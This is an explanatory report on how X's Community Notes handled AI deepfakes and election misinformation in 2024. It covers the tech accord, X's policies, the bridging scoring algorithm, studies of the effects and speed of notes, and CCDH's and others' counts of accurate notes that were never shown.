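# X Community Notes and AI-generated election misinformation in 2024

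## The 2024 accord, X's rules and how a Community Note is shown

Community Notes lets users of X, called Twitter until 2023, propose short corrections or context for posts they think are misleading. Other users rate each draft note, and X shows it under the post if enough raters with differing views find it helpful. Community Notes was X's main response to election falsehoods in 2024, when more than forty countries were due to vote. Those falsehoods included deepfakes, which are audio, video or images that AI makes or alters so that a real person appears to say or do something they never did. That February, X and other technology companies had promised to act against such material. Whether notes were enough to keep that promise depends partly on what X had committed to do and partly on how many accurate notes the public saw.

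### The promise made in Munich

X signed the AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), as did Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. The companies announced it at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February. Its commitments cover "Deceptive AI Election Content", meaning convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that either "deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice, or actions" of candidates, election officials and other key figures in an election, or mislead voters about "when, where, and how they can lawfully vote". The definition excludes false claims in text and "cheapfakes", which are clips doctored by ordinary editing, though the signatories acknowledged that cheapfakes can serve the same purposes.

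The signatories committed to eight steps "through 2024", two of which directly concern companies that run social platforms. One is "seeking to detect the distribution" of deceptive AI election content on their services. The accord's suggested methods include using detection technology, reading the identifiers that AI companies embed in their output, letting creators disclose their use of AI, and giving the public a way to report suspected fakes. The other is "seeking to appropriately address Deceptive AI Election Content we detect", in a manner "consistent with principles of free expression and safety". The accord's examples are adopting and publishing policies, and "working to provide contextual information" on realistic AI-generated media "where we can detect it". Platforms also agreed to pay attention to context, in particular to "safeguarding educational, documentary, artistic, satirical,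 and political expression". In a further step, they committed to being transparent about how they handle such content.

The accord does not require platforms to remove anything. The signatories called it a "voluntary framework of principles and actions", and it has no penalties or numerical targets. One of its stated goals is "swift and proportionate responses" to incidents, but it does not define "swift". Nearly every verb is softened by "seeking", "working" or "may include". A Community Note is clearly contextual information, so the accord allowed X to use it. It is less clear that a company is "seeking to detect" fakes when it relies on its users to find them, and that can only be judged by what X did during the year.

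### X's own rules

X entered 2024 with two written policies that reached the accord's subject. Under X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023), the company labels or removes media only where the third of these conditions holds along with at least one of the first two:

1. The media is significantly and deceptively altered, manipulated or fabricated.
2. The user has shared it in a deceptive manner or with false context.
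3. It is likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or do serious harm.

The factors X weighs under the first condition include simulating a real person with AI, and the harms it lists under the third include voter suppression.

X's penalties rise with the harm. In the worst cases, X makes the user delete the post. In less serious cases, it can attach a label or warning, reduce the post's visibility, or switch off likes, replies and reposts. It can also lock or suspend accounts that persist. Memes and satire are generally exempt unless they cause significant confusion about whether the media is authentic, so a deepfake parody that passes for real can lose its exemption. X may take no action when it cannot reliably tell whether someone has altered the media.

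X's *Civic integrity policy* (2023) covers the voting process. It bans false information about how to take part in an election, false claims meant to keep people from voting, intimidation, and fake affiliation with a candidate, party or electoral authority. It generally does not cover inaccurate statements about candidates, officials or parties. The stated penalty is a label and restricted reach. X said in August 2023 that the policy applies only for a limited period before and during an election. A cloned voice giving voters the wrong polling date could therefore break both this policy and the media policy, while a fake recording of a candidate confessing to a crime would mostly fall under the media policy.

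It is hard to tell how often X used these powers in 2024. X's *Global Transparency Report H1 2024* records about 10.7 million posts removed or labelled, and its *Global Transparency Report H2 2024* records another 10.1 million. Both totals are broken down by policy area, but neither breakdown has a category for manipulated media or civic integrity.

The filings X must make by law are more informative, though patchy. X's *California Terms of Service Report* (2024), which covers October to December 2023, lists 4 posts removed and 2,659 labelled under the media policy. Under the civic integrity policy, X removed 8 posts, restricted 18 and suspended 3 accounts. The 18 restricted posts had 462 views in total. Users could not report violations of either policy, because X relied on finding them itself. Over the same three months, X removed 616,226 posts for abuse and harassment.

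The European figures are even smaller. X's *DSA Transparency Report* (2024), which the EU's Digital Services Act requires, lists 2 removals for manipulated media between 21 October 2023 and 31 March 2024. In its next *DSA Transparency Report*, for April to September 2024, which included the European Parliament elections, X left the manipulated-media row blank for every member state. X's *California Terms of Service Report* (2025), on the second half of 2024, could have included counts from the American campaign, but X omitted them after a federal court barred California from enforcing the part of its law that required them.

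These low numbers could mean that there were few violations or that X did little to find them, and they do not measure how many deepfakes were on X. They do make it hard to argue that removing posts did much to limit deepfakes. The only sizeable figure is the 2,659 labels, which X did not break down by type of media.

Community Notes began as Birdwatch, a pilot that Twitter launched among users in the United States on 25 January 2021, originally to complement its own moderators. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and the feature was renamed Community Notes. Many employees were then dismissed or resigned, particularly in moderation and integrity, according to EU DisinfoLab (2024), a Brussels group that studies disinformation. In May 2023 X told the European Commission that it was withdrawing from the EU's voluntary code against disinformation. Nine months later it signed the 2024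 accord in Munich, which was also voluntary.

X presented the shift towards users as an improvement. Its head of government affairs for the US and Canada, Wifredo Fernández (2024), told Senator Mark Warner in a June letter that notes reduced the company's reliance on moderation that was "more centralized, manual and bespoke". X changed its written rules to match in November 2025, when it rewrote its civic integrity policy to put Community Notes first and reserve its own label for "critical escalations", as Sifaoui (2025) recorded in *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy*.

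### From draft to display

X users who enroll as contributors rate and write Community Notes. Applicants need an account more than six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules, and X admits them in batches, at random. New contributors start by rating other people's notes and earn the right to write their own after building a record. They can then propose a note on any post they think is misleading. At first only other contributors can see the note, and its status is "needs more ratings" until the scoring software assigns a different one.

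Contributors mark each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Birdwatch's first scoring rule was a supermajority: a note needed 84% of its ratings to be favourable. A large or well-organised group could get its way under such a rule, so Twitter replaced it with what is now called a bridging algorithm, which favours notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the method. The software tries to predict the rating that each user *u* gave each note *n*, on a scale where 1 is helpful and 0 is not:

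$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful, and *i<sub>u</sub>* is the leniency of this particular rater. The last term multiplies two viewpoint numbers, one for the rater and one for the note. The software infers these numbers from past ratings, without being given anyone's politics, and assigns similar numbers to people who tend to agree. The product raises the predicted rating when the two numbers have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The note's score is just the remaining term, *i<sub>n</sub>*, which represents the helpfulness that lenient raters and shared viewpoints can't explain.

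The software picks the values whose predictions best fit the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values of any term. The penalty weight is 0.15 on μ, *i<sub>u</sub>* and *i<sub>n</sub>* and 0.03 on the viewpoint numbers. Because the weight on viewpoint is a fifth of the weight on the other terms, the model attributes a note's popularity to shared viewpoint when that can explain the ratings.

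For example, suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (*i<sub>u</sub>* = 0), and they fall into two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Two notes get twenty ratings each, eighteen of them "helpful". For simplicity, we hold the raters' numbers fixed and solve only for the notes, applying the penalty once per rating.

| | Ratings from the +1 camp | Ratings from the −1 camp | Share helpful | Note's viewpoint | Note's own term |
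|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 18 helpful | 2 not helpful | 90% | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Note B | 9 helpful, 1 not | 9 helpful, 1 not | 90% | 0 | 0.61 |

The two camps treat Note B alike, so viewpoint explains nothing about it. The whole gap between its average rating of 0.9 and the general tendency of 0.2 goes to the note's own term, shrunk a little by the penalty: 0.7 ÷ 1.15 = 0.61. With Note A the model has a cheaper story available. The best fit has to satisfy two equations at once,

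$$0.7 = 1.15\,i_n + 0.8\,f_n \qquad\qquad 0.74 = 0.8\,i_n + 1.03\,f_n$$

where the 0.8 is the average viewpoint of the people who rated it. The solution is *f<sub>n</sub>* = 0.53 and *i<sub>n</sub>* = 0.24. Those values predict ratings of about 0.97 from the first camp and −0.10 from the second, very close to the real ones and zeros, so little is left over for the note itself to explain.

Twitter set the threshold for helpful status, which makes a note visible to everyone, at 0.40. Note B passes it and appears under the post. Note A stays at "needs more ratings", although both notes would have passed the old 84% rule. Unanimous support from only one camp is not enough. If twenty raters from the +1 camp all marked a note helpful and nobody from the other camp rated it, the note's own term would be only 0.13.

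A note that scores −0.08 or lower is rated "not helpful", and notes between the two cut-offs remain undecided. These are the 2022 settings. X was still changing the scorer in 2024, so they are a better guide to how the method works than to the exact numbers used that year.

In that version, a note also needed at least five ratings to get any verdict, and the median note in the pilot had four. After a provisional first round of scoring, the software dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with note writers whose notes had done badly, and then ran the calculation again without them. These filters removed roughly half of all raters and ratings.

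Wojcik and colleagues, most of them Twitter employees, acknowledged that they cared more about keeping bad notes off the site than about showing every good one, because of the risks to users and to the company's reputation. The formula accounts for accuracy only through raters' judgement, and the software can treat a correct note on a bitterly contested claim just as it treats Note A.

When a note reaches helpful status, X shows it directly below the post, where users can read it without clicking. Fernández wrote that X does not rank posts differently once they have a note, and X's *Civic Integrity* page now states that notes do not lead to removals, labels or reduced distribution. X staff do not write or rate notes, and they step in only when a note breaks X's rules.

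A contributor with a strong enough writing record (a "Writing Impact" of 10 or more, as of mid-2024) can mark a note as being about a post's image and not just the post itself. Once raters have found such a media note helpful, X's software looks for other posts with the same image and shows the note on those too, including new posts as they go up. Each rating stays tied to the post where the rater saw the note, which lets X spot posts that the note does not fit, such as one that shares a fake to debunk it. By June 2024, according to Fernández, about 3,500 media notes were showing on more than 331,000 posts, or roughly 95 posts per note.

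Media matching speeds up notes only on copies of a fake. The first media note still needs support from raters who tend to disagree, like any other note. The accord covers audio and video as well as images, but it is unclear whether matching worked in mid-2024 for the formats that worry people most. Fernández told Warner that the feature supported posts with a single image and that X was still working to extend it to video, yet elsewhere in the same letter he described matches growing as "images and video" were reused.

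## X's defense of Community Notes and the studies behind it

Senator Warner had asked the accord's signatories how they were carrying it out, and Fernández answered for X on 7 June 2024. He described X's rules on manipulated media, impersonation and voting, but gave the most space to Community Notes, which he defended with X's own figures and outside studies. Those studies are mostly sound, and later work using a different method broadly agrees with them. But the research also found that a typical note appears after most of the sharing is over. Fernández treated this delay only as something X was already fixing.

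### The letter to Warner

Fernández mainly argued that contributors, not X, choose which notes appear, and that requiring agreement across viewpoints helps stop one side from pushing its notes through. The idea is older than Musk's ownership. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, team members recalled looking at Wikipedia, which was huge and had volunteers who usually updated it within minutes of the news, but also had problems with trust and bias. They hoped that people who saw a reasonable note under a post would read it and reach their own conclusions.

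X employees don't approve individual notes, so Fernández's claim is true in that narrow sense. But they wrote the scoring formula and set the threshold a note has to reach.

Fernández also pointed out that X publishes its scoring code and releases all contributions daily. Independent researchers have used both. In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) reran the published scorer on X's data. They confirmed that notes needed a score of about 0.40 to be shown, though some notes above that threshold were still marked as needing more ratings. The rerun required high-performance computers, which limits who can inspect the system this way. Even then, the researchers could calculate only each note's final score, not how the score had changed as ratings came in.

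X also argued that notes reduce its need for "time-consuming interactions with third parties", but notes still draw on outside professionals. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, classified the links in 664,000 English-language notes and found that at least 5% of the notes cited a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes with helpful status and 1% among those rated not helpful. They concluded that successful community moderation "heavily relies" on fact-checkers. That seems too strong for a 7% share, although counting links misses writers who read a fact-check and then cited its sources instead. Notes relied more on fact-checkers for posts tied to conspiracy theories and other broad narratives, which would include claims of a stolen election.

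According to Fernández's letter, X had more than 500,000 contributors in 70 countries. In the first four months of 2024 it showed over 29,000 notes, compared with about 37,000 in all of 2023. Users saw the 2024 notes more than 9 billion times, or roughly 310,000 views per note. Fernández presented media notes, which users had already seen 1.1 billion times, as especially important for AI-generated content. He wrote that notes had identified, among other things, reported deepfake audio of politicians and military officials.

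These totals show that notes reach many people, but not how many people saw the same posts before the note appeared or how many false posts never got a note. Fernández gave no separate figures for elections or deepfakes and did not mention what share of proposed notes X displayed.

Fernández named the accord only in his closing paragraph and did not go through its commitments one by one. He wrote that X would label deepfakes that a credible source had debunked, and that it was working on a way for users to label their own AI-generated posts. On detection, he wrote that X was "exploring product interventions", nearly four months after it had promised in Munich to seek to detect deceptive AI election content. He did not claim that notes alone would satisfy the accord, but they were the only measure against misleading media for which he gave results.

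X defended notes again that October, after the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that tracks online speech, reported that many accurate notes on election posts had never appeared. Keith Coleman, the X vice president in charge of Community Notes, said in a statement that the program "maintains a high bar to ..." (Ortutay, 2024). On this view, X has to leave out some accurate notes because a lower bar would let through more wrong or one-sided ones, and readers might then stop believing the good notes.

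Coleman added that thousands of notes on elections and politics had qualified to be shown in 2024. In the previous month alone, he said, X had shown hundreds of them on thousands of posts, and users had seen them tens of millions of times. Even 99 million views, the upper limit of that range, would be less than 5% of the roughly 2.25 billion monthly views that notes of all kinds had averaged at the start of the year, though the month fell in the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

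### Trust and accuracy

The trust study that Fernández cited, *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024), came from the University of Giessen in Germany. The researchers showed 36 posts, half of them misleading, to 1,810 Americans balanced by political leaning. One group saw only the posts. With each misleading post, a second group saw a short flag attributed to expert fact-checkers, a third saw a similar flag attributed to other users, and a fourth saw a real Community Note that explained what was wrong.

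On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' trust averaged 0.63 for notes, 0.59 for expert flags and 0.57 for community flags. Notes also helped participants recognise misleading posts the most, raising their ratings of how misleading those posts were by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for expert flags.

Fernández reported the result fairly and acknowledged that the context in the notes was the likely reason for it. But that reason weakens the case for leaving corrections to users. People trusted the community flag slightly less than the expert one, so the advantage seems to come from the explanation rather than the crowd. The experiment had no group that saw an explanation by experts, so it doesn't rule out that X could have earned as much trust by adding a few sentences of evidence to its own labels.

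The benefit was also uneven. Trust in notes averaged 0.68 among Biden supporters and 0.58 among Trump supporters. When a misleading post favoured their own side, replacing an expert flag with a note raised trust by 6.4 points among Biden supporters and 2.3 points among Trump supporters.

To argue that notes are accurate, Fernández relied on a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, led by John Ayers of the University of California San Diego. The researchers found 657 notes on vaccine posts from the year starting 12 December 2022, according to The Washington Times (2024). Reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, checked a random sample of 205, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. They judged 97.5% of the sampled notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate.

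This is good evidence for Coleman's high bar, at least on vaccines, but it may not apply to election deepfakes. Raters can compare a vaccine claim with years of published research, but they may have almost nothing to check a new recording of a candidate against in the first few hours. The study also doesn't show how many false vaccine posts went without a note.

### What a note does to a post's spread

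Fernández cited one study that found 61% fewer reposts after a note appeared, and another that found a drop of about 50% and an 80% increase in deletions. The 61% comes from early work by Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, whose estimate has changed little since. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski et al., 2024) put the reduction at 62.0%, and the final version, published in *Nature Communications* under nearly the same title (Chuai, Pilarski et al., 2026), put it at 61.2%.

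The researchers collected repost counts for about 237,000 English-language posts from October 2022 to June 2024, all with at least one proposed note. About 36,000 had a publicly visible note. Because reposts decline as any post ages, the researchers had to separate the note's effect from the decline that would have happened anyway. They paired each noted post with a similar post whose proposed notes never appeared, matching them on features such as the author's following, the topic and the tone. They assigned the second post a hypothetical display time for its note to match the first, then compared how much reposting slowed in each group, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

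For example, suppose hourly reposts fall from 100 to 50 in the comparison group and from 100 to 19.4 in the group with notes. Without notes, reposts in the second group should also have fallen to 50. The note's estimated effect is therefore the difference between 50 and 19.4, a 61.2% reduction.

The method assumes that the two groups of posts would slow at the same rate if no notes appeared. Chuai and colleagues found negligible differences between the groups in the hours before display, and a test with a placebo group showed no effect, so the estimate looks solid. One remaining worry is that posts whose notes never appeared may have been less clearly false.

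The median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but noted posts got, on average, half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours. Because so many reposts came before the notes, notes reduced a post's total reposts, including those made before the note appeared, by an average of only 14.9% (15.3% in the 2024 version). The researchers estimated that the reduction would have been 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after the post. They detected no effect on total reposts for notes that took more than a day to appear.

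A separate team reached similar conclusions using a different method. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts with proposed notes from March to June 2023, recording reposts, likes, replies and views every five minutes. A note reached helpful status on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of posts whose notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the blend's history matched the real post's as closely as possible until the note appeared. They then used the blend to estimate what would have happened without the note, and took the gap between the two after 48 hours as the note's effect.

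The average noted post had 1,975 reposts, 259 fewer than the 2,234 of its synthetic control. Only about 562 of the expected 2,234 were still to come when the note appeared. The 259 missing reposts are 46.1% of those 562, which measures how well a note works once people can see it. They are 11.6% of the full 2,234, which measures how much the note changes the post's total spread.

| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's life | Share that came before the note |
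|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% | 75% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% | 70% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% | 68% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% | 59% |

Views are the most important measure for a deepfake that could mislead voters, but notes reduced views less than other kinds of engagement. This makes sense because X does not lower the ranking of noted posts. People who read a note often decide not to share the post, but they have already seen it. The average noted post got 2.73 million views, compared with an estimated 2.89 million without the note.

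Speed mattered here too. Notes that appeared within 12 hours cut total reposts by 24.9%, while those that took more than 47 hours cut them by 0.1%. Views of posts in the slowest group grew 13.6% more than expected after the note appeared, perhaps because the note drew attention to posts people had stopped looking at.

Some findings are encouraging for AI-generated media. Slaughter and colleagues found larger reductions on posts with images or video than on text, and some of the largest where note writers had flagged altered media, though they cautioned that these were only associations. Chuai and colleagues also found a stronger effect on posts with media (64.4%, against 53.9% for those without). But they found a weaker effect on political posts (57.8%, against 63.6% for other topics) and on posts by verified accounts (58.9%, against 73.8% for unverified ones). A political deepfake from a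 verified account would fall into one category where the effect was stronger and two where it was weaker.

Notes also lead some authors to take their posts down. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above the 0.40 threshold with posts whose notes fell just short, and found that the odds of deletion were 94.3% higher above the line. The change in odds overstates the change in probability. In the 2024 version of the paper, authors had deleted 17.3% of posts with public notes and 9.8% of the rest. The share of posts that disappeared because X had suspended the author, or because the author had made them private, did not jump at the threshold. Another study, described in the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, found that authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with public notes.

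Both teams studied spread only on posts where a note appeared, so their averages leave out false posts that never got one. The averages may also understate the effect of media notes. Chuai and colleagues tracked only posts for which someone had proposed a note, so they missed copies that automatically got a media note written for another post, often immediately.

### Attempts to make notes faster

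Fernández agreed that speed was "key to notes' effectiveness". In the first days of the Israel-Hamas war, he wrote, notes had appeared a median of five hours after the post, not counting media notes. X had also cut three to five hours from the typical scoring time over the previous year. The five-hour figure comes from a few days of intense public attention, and it is not much shorter than the time a post takes to get half its reposts. X notifies people who engaged with a post before its note appeared, which helps with late notes but doesn't reach people who saw the post without engaging.

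In October 2024, shortly before the US election, X launched Lightning Notes. Engadget's *X is trying to make Community Notes faster with 'lightning notes'* reported that X had "re-architected" the scoring system so that notes could appear less than 20 minutes after a post. X's announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, included only the fastest times, 14 minutes 33 seconds after someone wrote the note and 18 minutes 20 seconds after the post, and no average. The change came too late for most of that year's elections, including the European Parliament vote in June.

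Since July 2025, X has let developers run AI accounts that write notes, though people still rate them. In February 2026 it added Collaborative Notes, in which an AI drafts a note when a contributor requests one, and contributors then rate the draft and suggest changes, as Engadget reported in *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI writers produced 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception. Fernández's argument that the people decide therefore now depends mainly on the human raters.

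The measured gain in speed is modest so far. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) analysed notes from September 2025 to March 2026 for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes European-style content rules. X displayed 18.0% of the notes proposed by AI accounts and 8.9% of those proposed by humans. The median wait for a first verdict, whether helpful or not, was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference that was not statistically significant. Over the seven months, the typical wait fell from about 7.5 hours to about 5. Among notes that received a verdict, only 13% of AI notes and 16% of human notes received it within two hours.

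Human raters are a bottleneck, since even a note that an AI writes in seconds has to wait for them. AI may save more time by proposing notes sooner after a post appears. Purnell's figures exclude that saving because they start when someone submits the note, whereas the 18.1-hour median that Chuai and colleagues found starts when the post appears.

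## CCDH's October 2024 analysis and other counts of notes never shown

A note that never reaches helpful status stays hidden from the public, however fast the scoring becomes. Critics argue that this happens most on divisive topics, because the system requires agreement between people who usually disagree. Their best-known evidence is *Rated Not Helpful*, a study the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published on 30 October 2024, six days before the US presidential election. CCDH reported that X was not showing 74% of the accurate notes on misleading election posts. The study holds up fairly well, but the 74% doesn't measure quite what CCDH said it did, and the correct figure is worse for X.

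### How CCDH got its numbers

CCDH started from the file of notes that X publishes, which then held more than a million, and narrowed it in stages:

1. It kept notes written between 1 January and 25 August 2024 whose text contained a voting term such as "ballot", "voter", "drop box" or "EVM" (electronic voting machine).
2. It grouped the notes by post and kept posts whose notes had at least 150 ratings between them, which left 3,192 posts.
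3. Researchers read those posts and kept the ones in English that made checkable statements about US elections or candidates. There were 470.
4. They searched for independent fact-checks, from outlets such as AP and PolitiFact, that rated the claims misleading or false, and dropped posts from before 2024. That left 283 posts.
5. They judged whether each post had at least one accurate note. The note had to explain what was wrong with the post, agree with an independent fact-check and cite a reputable source.

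For the last test, CCDH's main text requires a reputable source of any kind, while its appendix requires a link to a fact-check. Borenstein and colleagues found that few notes contain such a link. If CCDH applied the stricter rule, it probably missed some accurate notes that cited other sources, such as official election results.

The 283 posts fell into three groups. The figures for posts with no accurate note come from subtracting the other two groups from CCDH's totals.

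| | Posts | Total views | Average views per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate note proposed but not shown | 209 | 2.27 billion | 10.9 million |
| Note shown | 20 | 50 million | 2.5 million |
| No accurate note proposed | 54 | 591 million | 11.0 million |
| All misleading posts | 283 | 2.91 billion | 10.3 million |

The 74% is the share of misleading posts (209 of 283) that had an accurate note the public couldn't see. In its headline, CCDH called it the share of accurate notes that X did not show, but 54 of the 283 posts had no accurate note. Without them, the share is 91% (209 of 229). The Washington Post used that figure in *Elon Musk says X users fight falsehoods. The falsehoods are winning* (2024), which The Spokesman-Review reprinted. X showed a note on 7% of all the misleading posts and on 9% of those with an accurate note.

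The choice of denominator also affects who appears to be at fault. Nobody had written a note that met CCDH's standard on the 54 posts, whereas contributors had written one on each of the 209, but it failed to get through the rating system. All but one of those 209 notes had the status "needs more ratings" rather than being rejected. A lack of ratings is unlikely to be the main reason, given the 150-rating minimum, although those ratings could be spread over several notes on the same post.

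### Billions of views and "13 times"

CCDH rounded the views of the 209 posts down to 2.2 billion. This is a count of views, not people, and it includes views from before any note could have appeared. Nearly half of the views came from 73 posts claiming that Democrats were importing illegal voters. Another 574 million came from 24 posts calling voting systems unreliable. The 79 posts claiming that the 2020 election was stolen were the largest group, but they had only 184 million views.

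CCDH's other prominent figure is that misleading posts got 13 times as many views as their notes. It covers only the 20 posts that displayed a note, which had 50.1 million views, compared with 3.84 million for the notes. The report's introduction wrongly describes this as a comparison between posts without notes and posts with them. Almost half of the posts' views came from one post, in which the activist Laura Loomer claimed that President Biden was having a medical emergency on Air Force One. It got 23.3 million views, while its note, which took nearly 16 hours to appear, got 661,100. Without that post, the ratio falls from 13 to about 8.

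The 20 posts also give a rough idea of how many views the missing notes would have reached. Only 7.7% of the views on those posts came with a note. If notes on the 209 posts had reached the same share, they would have accompanied about 174 million of the 2.27 billion views.

### Testing the study

The 150-rating minimum probably favoured the most contested posts, because people are more likely to rate a note when they care about the dispute. CCDH's result therefore describes prominent, heavily disputed claims and may not apply to every false post about the election.

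Deletions probably made X look slightly worse in CCDH's analysis. CCDH wrote that the 209 posts were still live when it studied them, and it recorded view counts for every post in the sample, so any post that its author had deleted after getting a note would presumably have dropped out. This is an inference, since CCDH does not discuss deletions. Adding back deleted posts at the rates Chuai and colleagues found for posts with and without public notes gives roughly 24 posts with a displayed note and 232 with an accurate note that X did not show. This lowers the share not shown only from 91.3% to 90.5%.

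CCDH counted only the notes on display when it checked, so a note that had appeared but later lost helpful status counted as not shown. Its researchers also judged accuracy themselves, and the appendix does not mention a second reviewer.

CCDH is also not a neutral party. In its report, it urged X to rebuild its moderation teams, advertisers to reconsider their spending, and lawmakers to reform Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. X had sued CCDH over earlier research, alleging a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to Engadget's *X’s Community Notes feature has one job* (2024). A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024. X had objected to CCDH's automated collection of data from the site, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*.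 For the 2024 report, CCDH took the notes and their statuses from X's public files, so other researchers can check much of its work.

X deserves some credit for publishing even the notes it never displayed. Meta adopted a similar system in 2025 but publishes only the notes it displays. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) counted 1,669 displayed notes about US politics in the month before the 2026 midterms, but could not count those that were never displayed.

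The 74% and 91% figures are not specific to deepfakes. CCDH searched for voting terms in the text of notes, so it would have missed a note saying only that a clip was AI-generated. Most of the posts it found made familiar claims about fraud, immigrants or voting machines, and people can make such claims without AI. The one AI-generated item that CCDH singled out, a video using a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, accounted for about 6% of the 2.27 billion views.

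### Other counts from 2024

The Post also did its own count of every note proposed in 2024 that contained "Biden", "Kamala", "Harris", "Trump", "vote" or "elect". By 27 October, X was showing 7.4% of them. For notes proposed in October, the rate was 5.7%, though some of the newest may still have been waiting for ratings. Notes that appeared typically took more than 11 hours to do so.

These are display rates for notes, not posts, and they count bad notes that should not be shown. A study must first judge accuracy, as CCDH's did, to show whether what Coleman called X's "high bar" is also keeping out good notes. The Post's data also complicates the critics' argument about division. Across all topics, X showed 8.6% of the notes proposed in 2024, so election notes did only slightly worse than notes in general.

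The Post found no sign that X was protecting Musk. X had shown notes on 24 of his posts in 2024, just under 4% of those with a proposed note and only slightly below the average for prominent accounts. CCDH had earlier found no notes on 50 of Musk's posts that made false or misleading election claims. At a rate of 4%, only about two of those 50 posts would show a note, so finding none is weak evidence of favouritism. Notes on Republican politicians' posts were four times as likely to be approved as notes on Democrats' posts. That could reflect differences in what the two parties posted or in the quality of the notes, which the Post's count doesn't separate.

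Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, looked at notes written on election day, 5 November. It selected 166 posts about the US election that had at least one note with more than 100 ratings, and judged that only 55 made checkable claims. Of those, 16 (29%) carried a note with helpful status. This share is much higher than CCDH's 7%, but a checkable post is not necessarily false, and many of the notes concerned easy subjects such as celebrity endorsements. With only 55 posts, chance could also move the result by ten points or more.

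Display rates for notes and posts differ so much because a post can have several notes. The 166 posts in Poynter's sample had 849 notes, about five each. Even if X had displayed one note on every post, it would have displayed only about 20% of the notes.

These counts all leave out posts for which nobody proposed a note. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* instead starts from 894 posts that fact-checkers in 22 countries had found misleading around the 2024 European Parliament elections. When Science Feedback checked them on 7 November 2024, 615 (68.8%) had no visible note or label and 174 (19.5%) were gone. Another 86 had a Community Note, five of them with a warning label as well, and 19 had only a label. Notes were therefore displayed on just under 10% of the posts. Even if every missing post had once had a note,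 the share would have been only 29%.

Science Feedback also found 2.44 displayed notes per 1,000 users in Denmark and 0.08 in Hungary. It matched notes to countries by language, which is a crude method. Still, political division seems unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap, and a shortage of active contributors in some countries is a more likely cause.

A shortage of notes can affect American posts too. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) examined 50 widely shared posts with false claims about who had tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Just over 20% received a note, and only about 15% of the rest had a proposed one. The researchers, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, also reviewed the 25 proposed notes about the US election that had received the most ratings. They judged 11 accurate,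 necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two of those.

| Count | What it started from | Display rate |
|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 229 misleading US election posts with an accurate note | 9% of posts |
| The Post | US election notes proposed in 2024, to 27 October | 7.4% of notes |
| Poynter | 55 checkable posts with heavily rated notes, US election day | 29% of posts |
| Science Feedback | 894 posts that European fact-checkers found misleading | 10% of posts |
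| De la Fuente and colleagues | 11 accurate notes among the 25 most rated on the US election | 18% of notes |

### Why accurate notes stall

Raters probably disagree honestly about some of these notes. They have to decide whether a post needs a note as well as whether the note is true. CCDH's sample includes Musk's post that "The Dem Party goal is to import voters", which is partly a claim about motives, and a fair-minded rater might treat it as opinion. Contributors also write many poor notes. ISD's reviewers rejected 14 of the 25 notes they examined, and a third of the helpful notes in Poynter's sample were on posts with nothing to check.

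Honest disagreement is a much weaker explanation when the facts are simple and public, as they were in Los Angeles in June 2026. During the count for the mayoral primary, an automated Associated Press feed added about 24,000 votes for a group of candidates that included the mayor, Karen Bass, and sixty seconds later added votes for Spencer Pratt, a conservative challenger. Someone took a screenshot between the two updates, and posts soon claimed that Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes. He had gained 21,870 across the two updates, more than Bass had. The county's records were public, and the US attorney in Los Angeles, a Trump appointee, called the claim false.

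DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts making the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked the claim, but none of the 60 reached helpful status. The notes had plenty of ratings, and a dashboard from Toronto Metropolitan University classed nearly all of them as having no consensus. DiResta concluded that party-line disagreement can block a basic fact-check.

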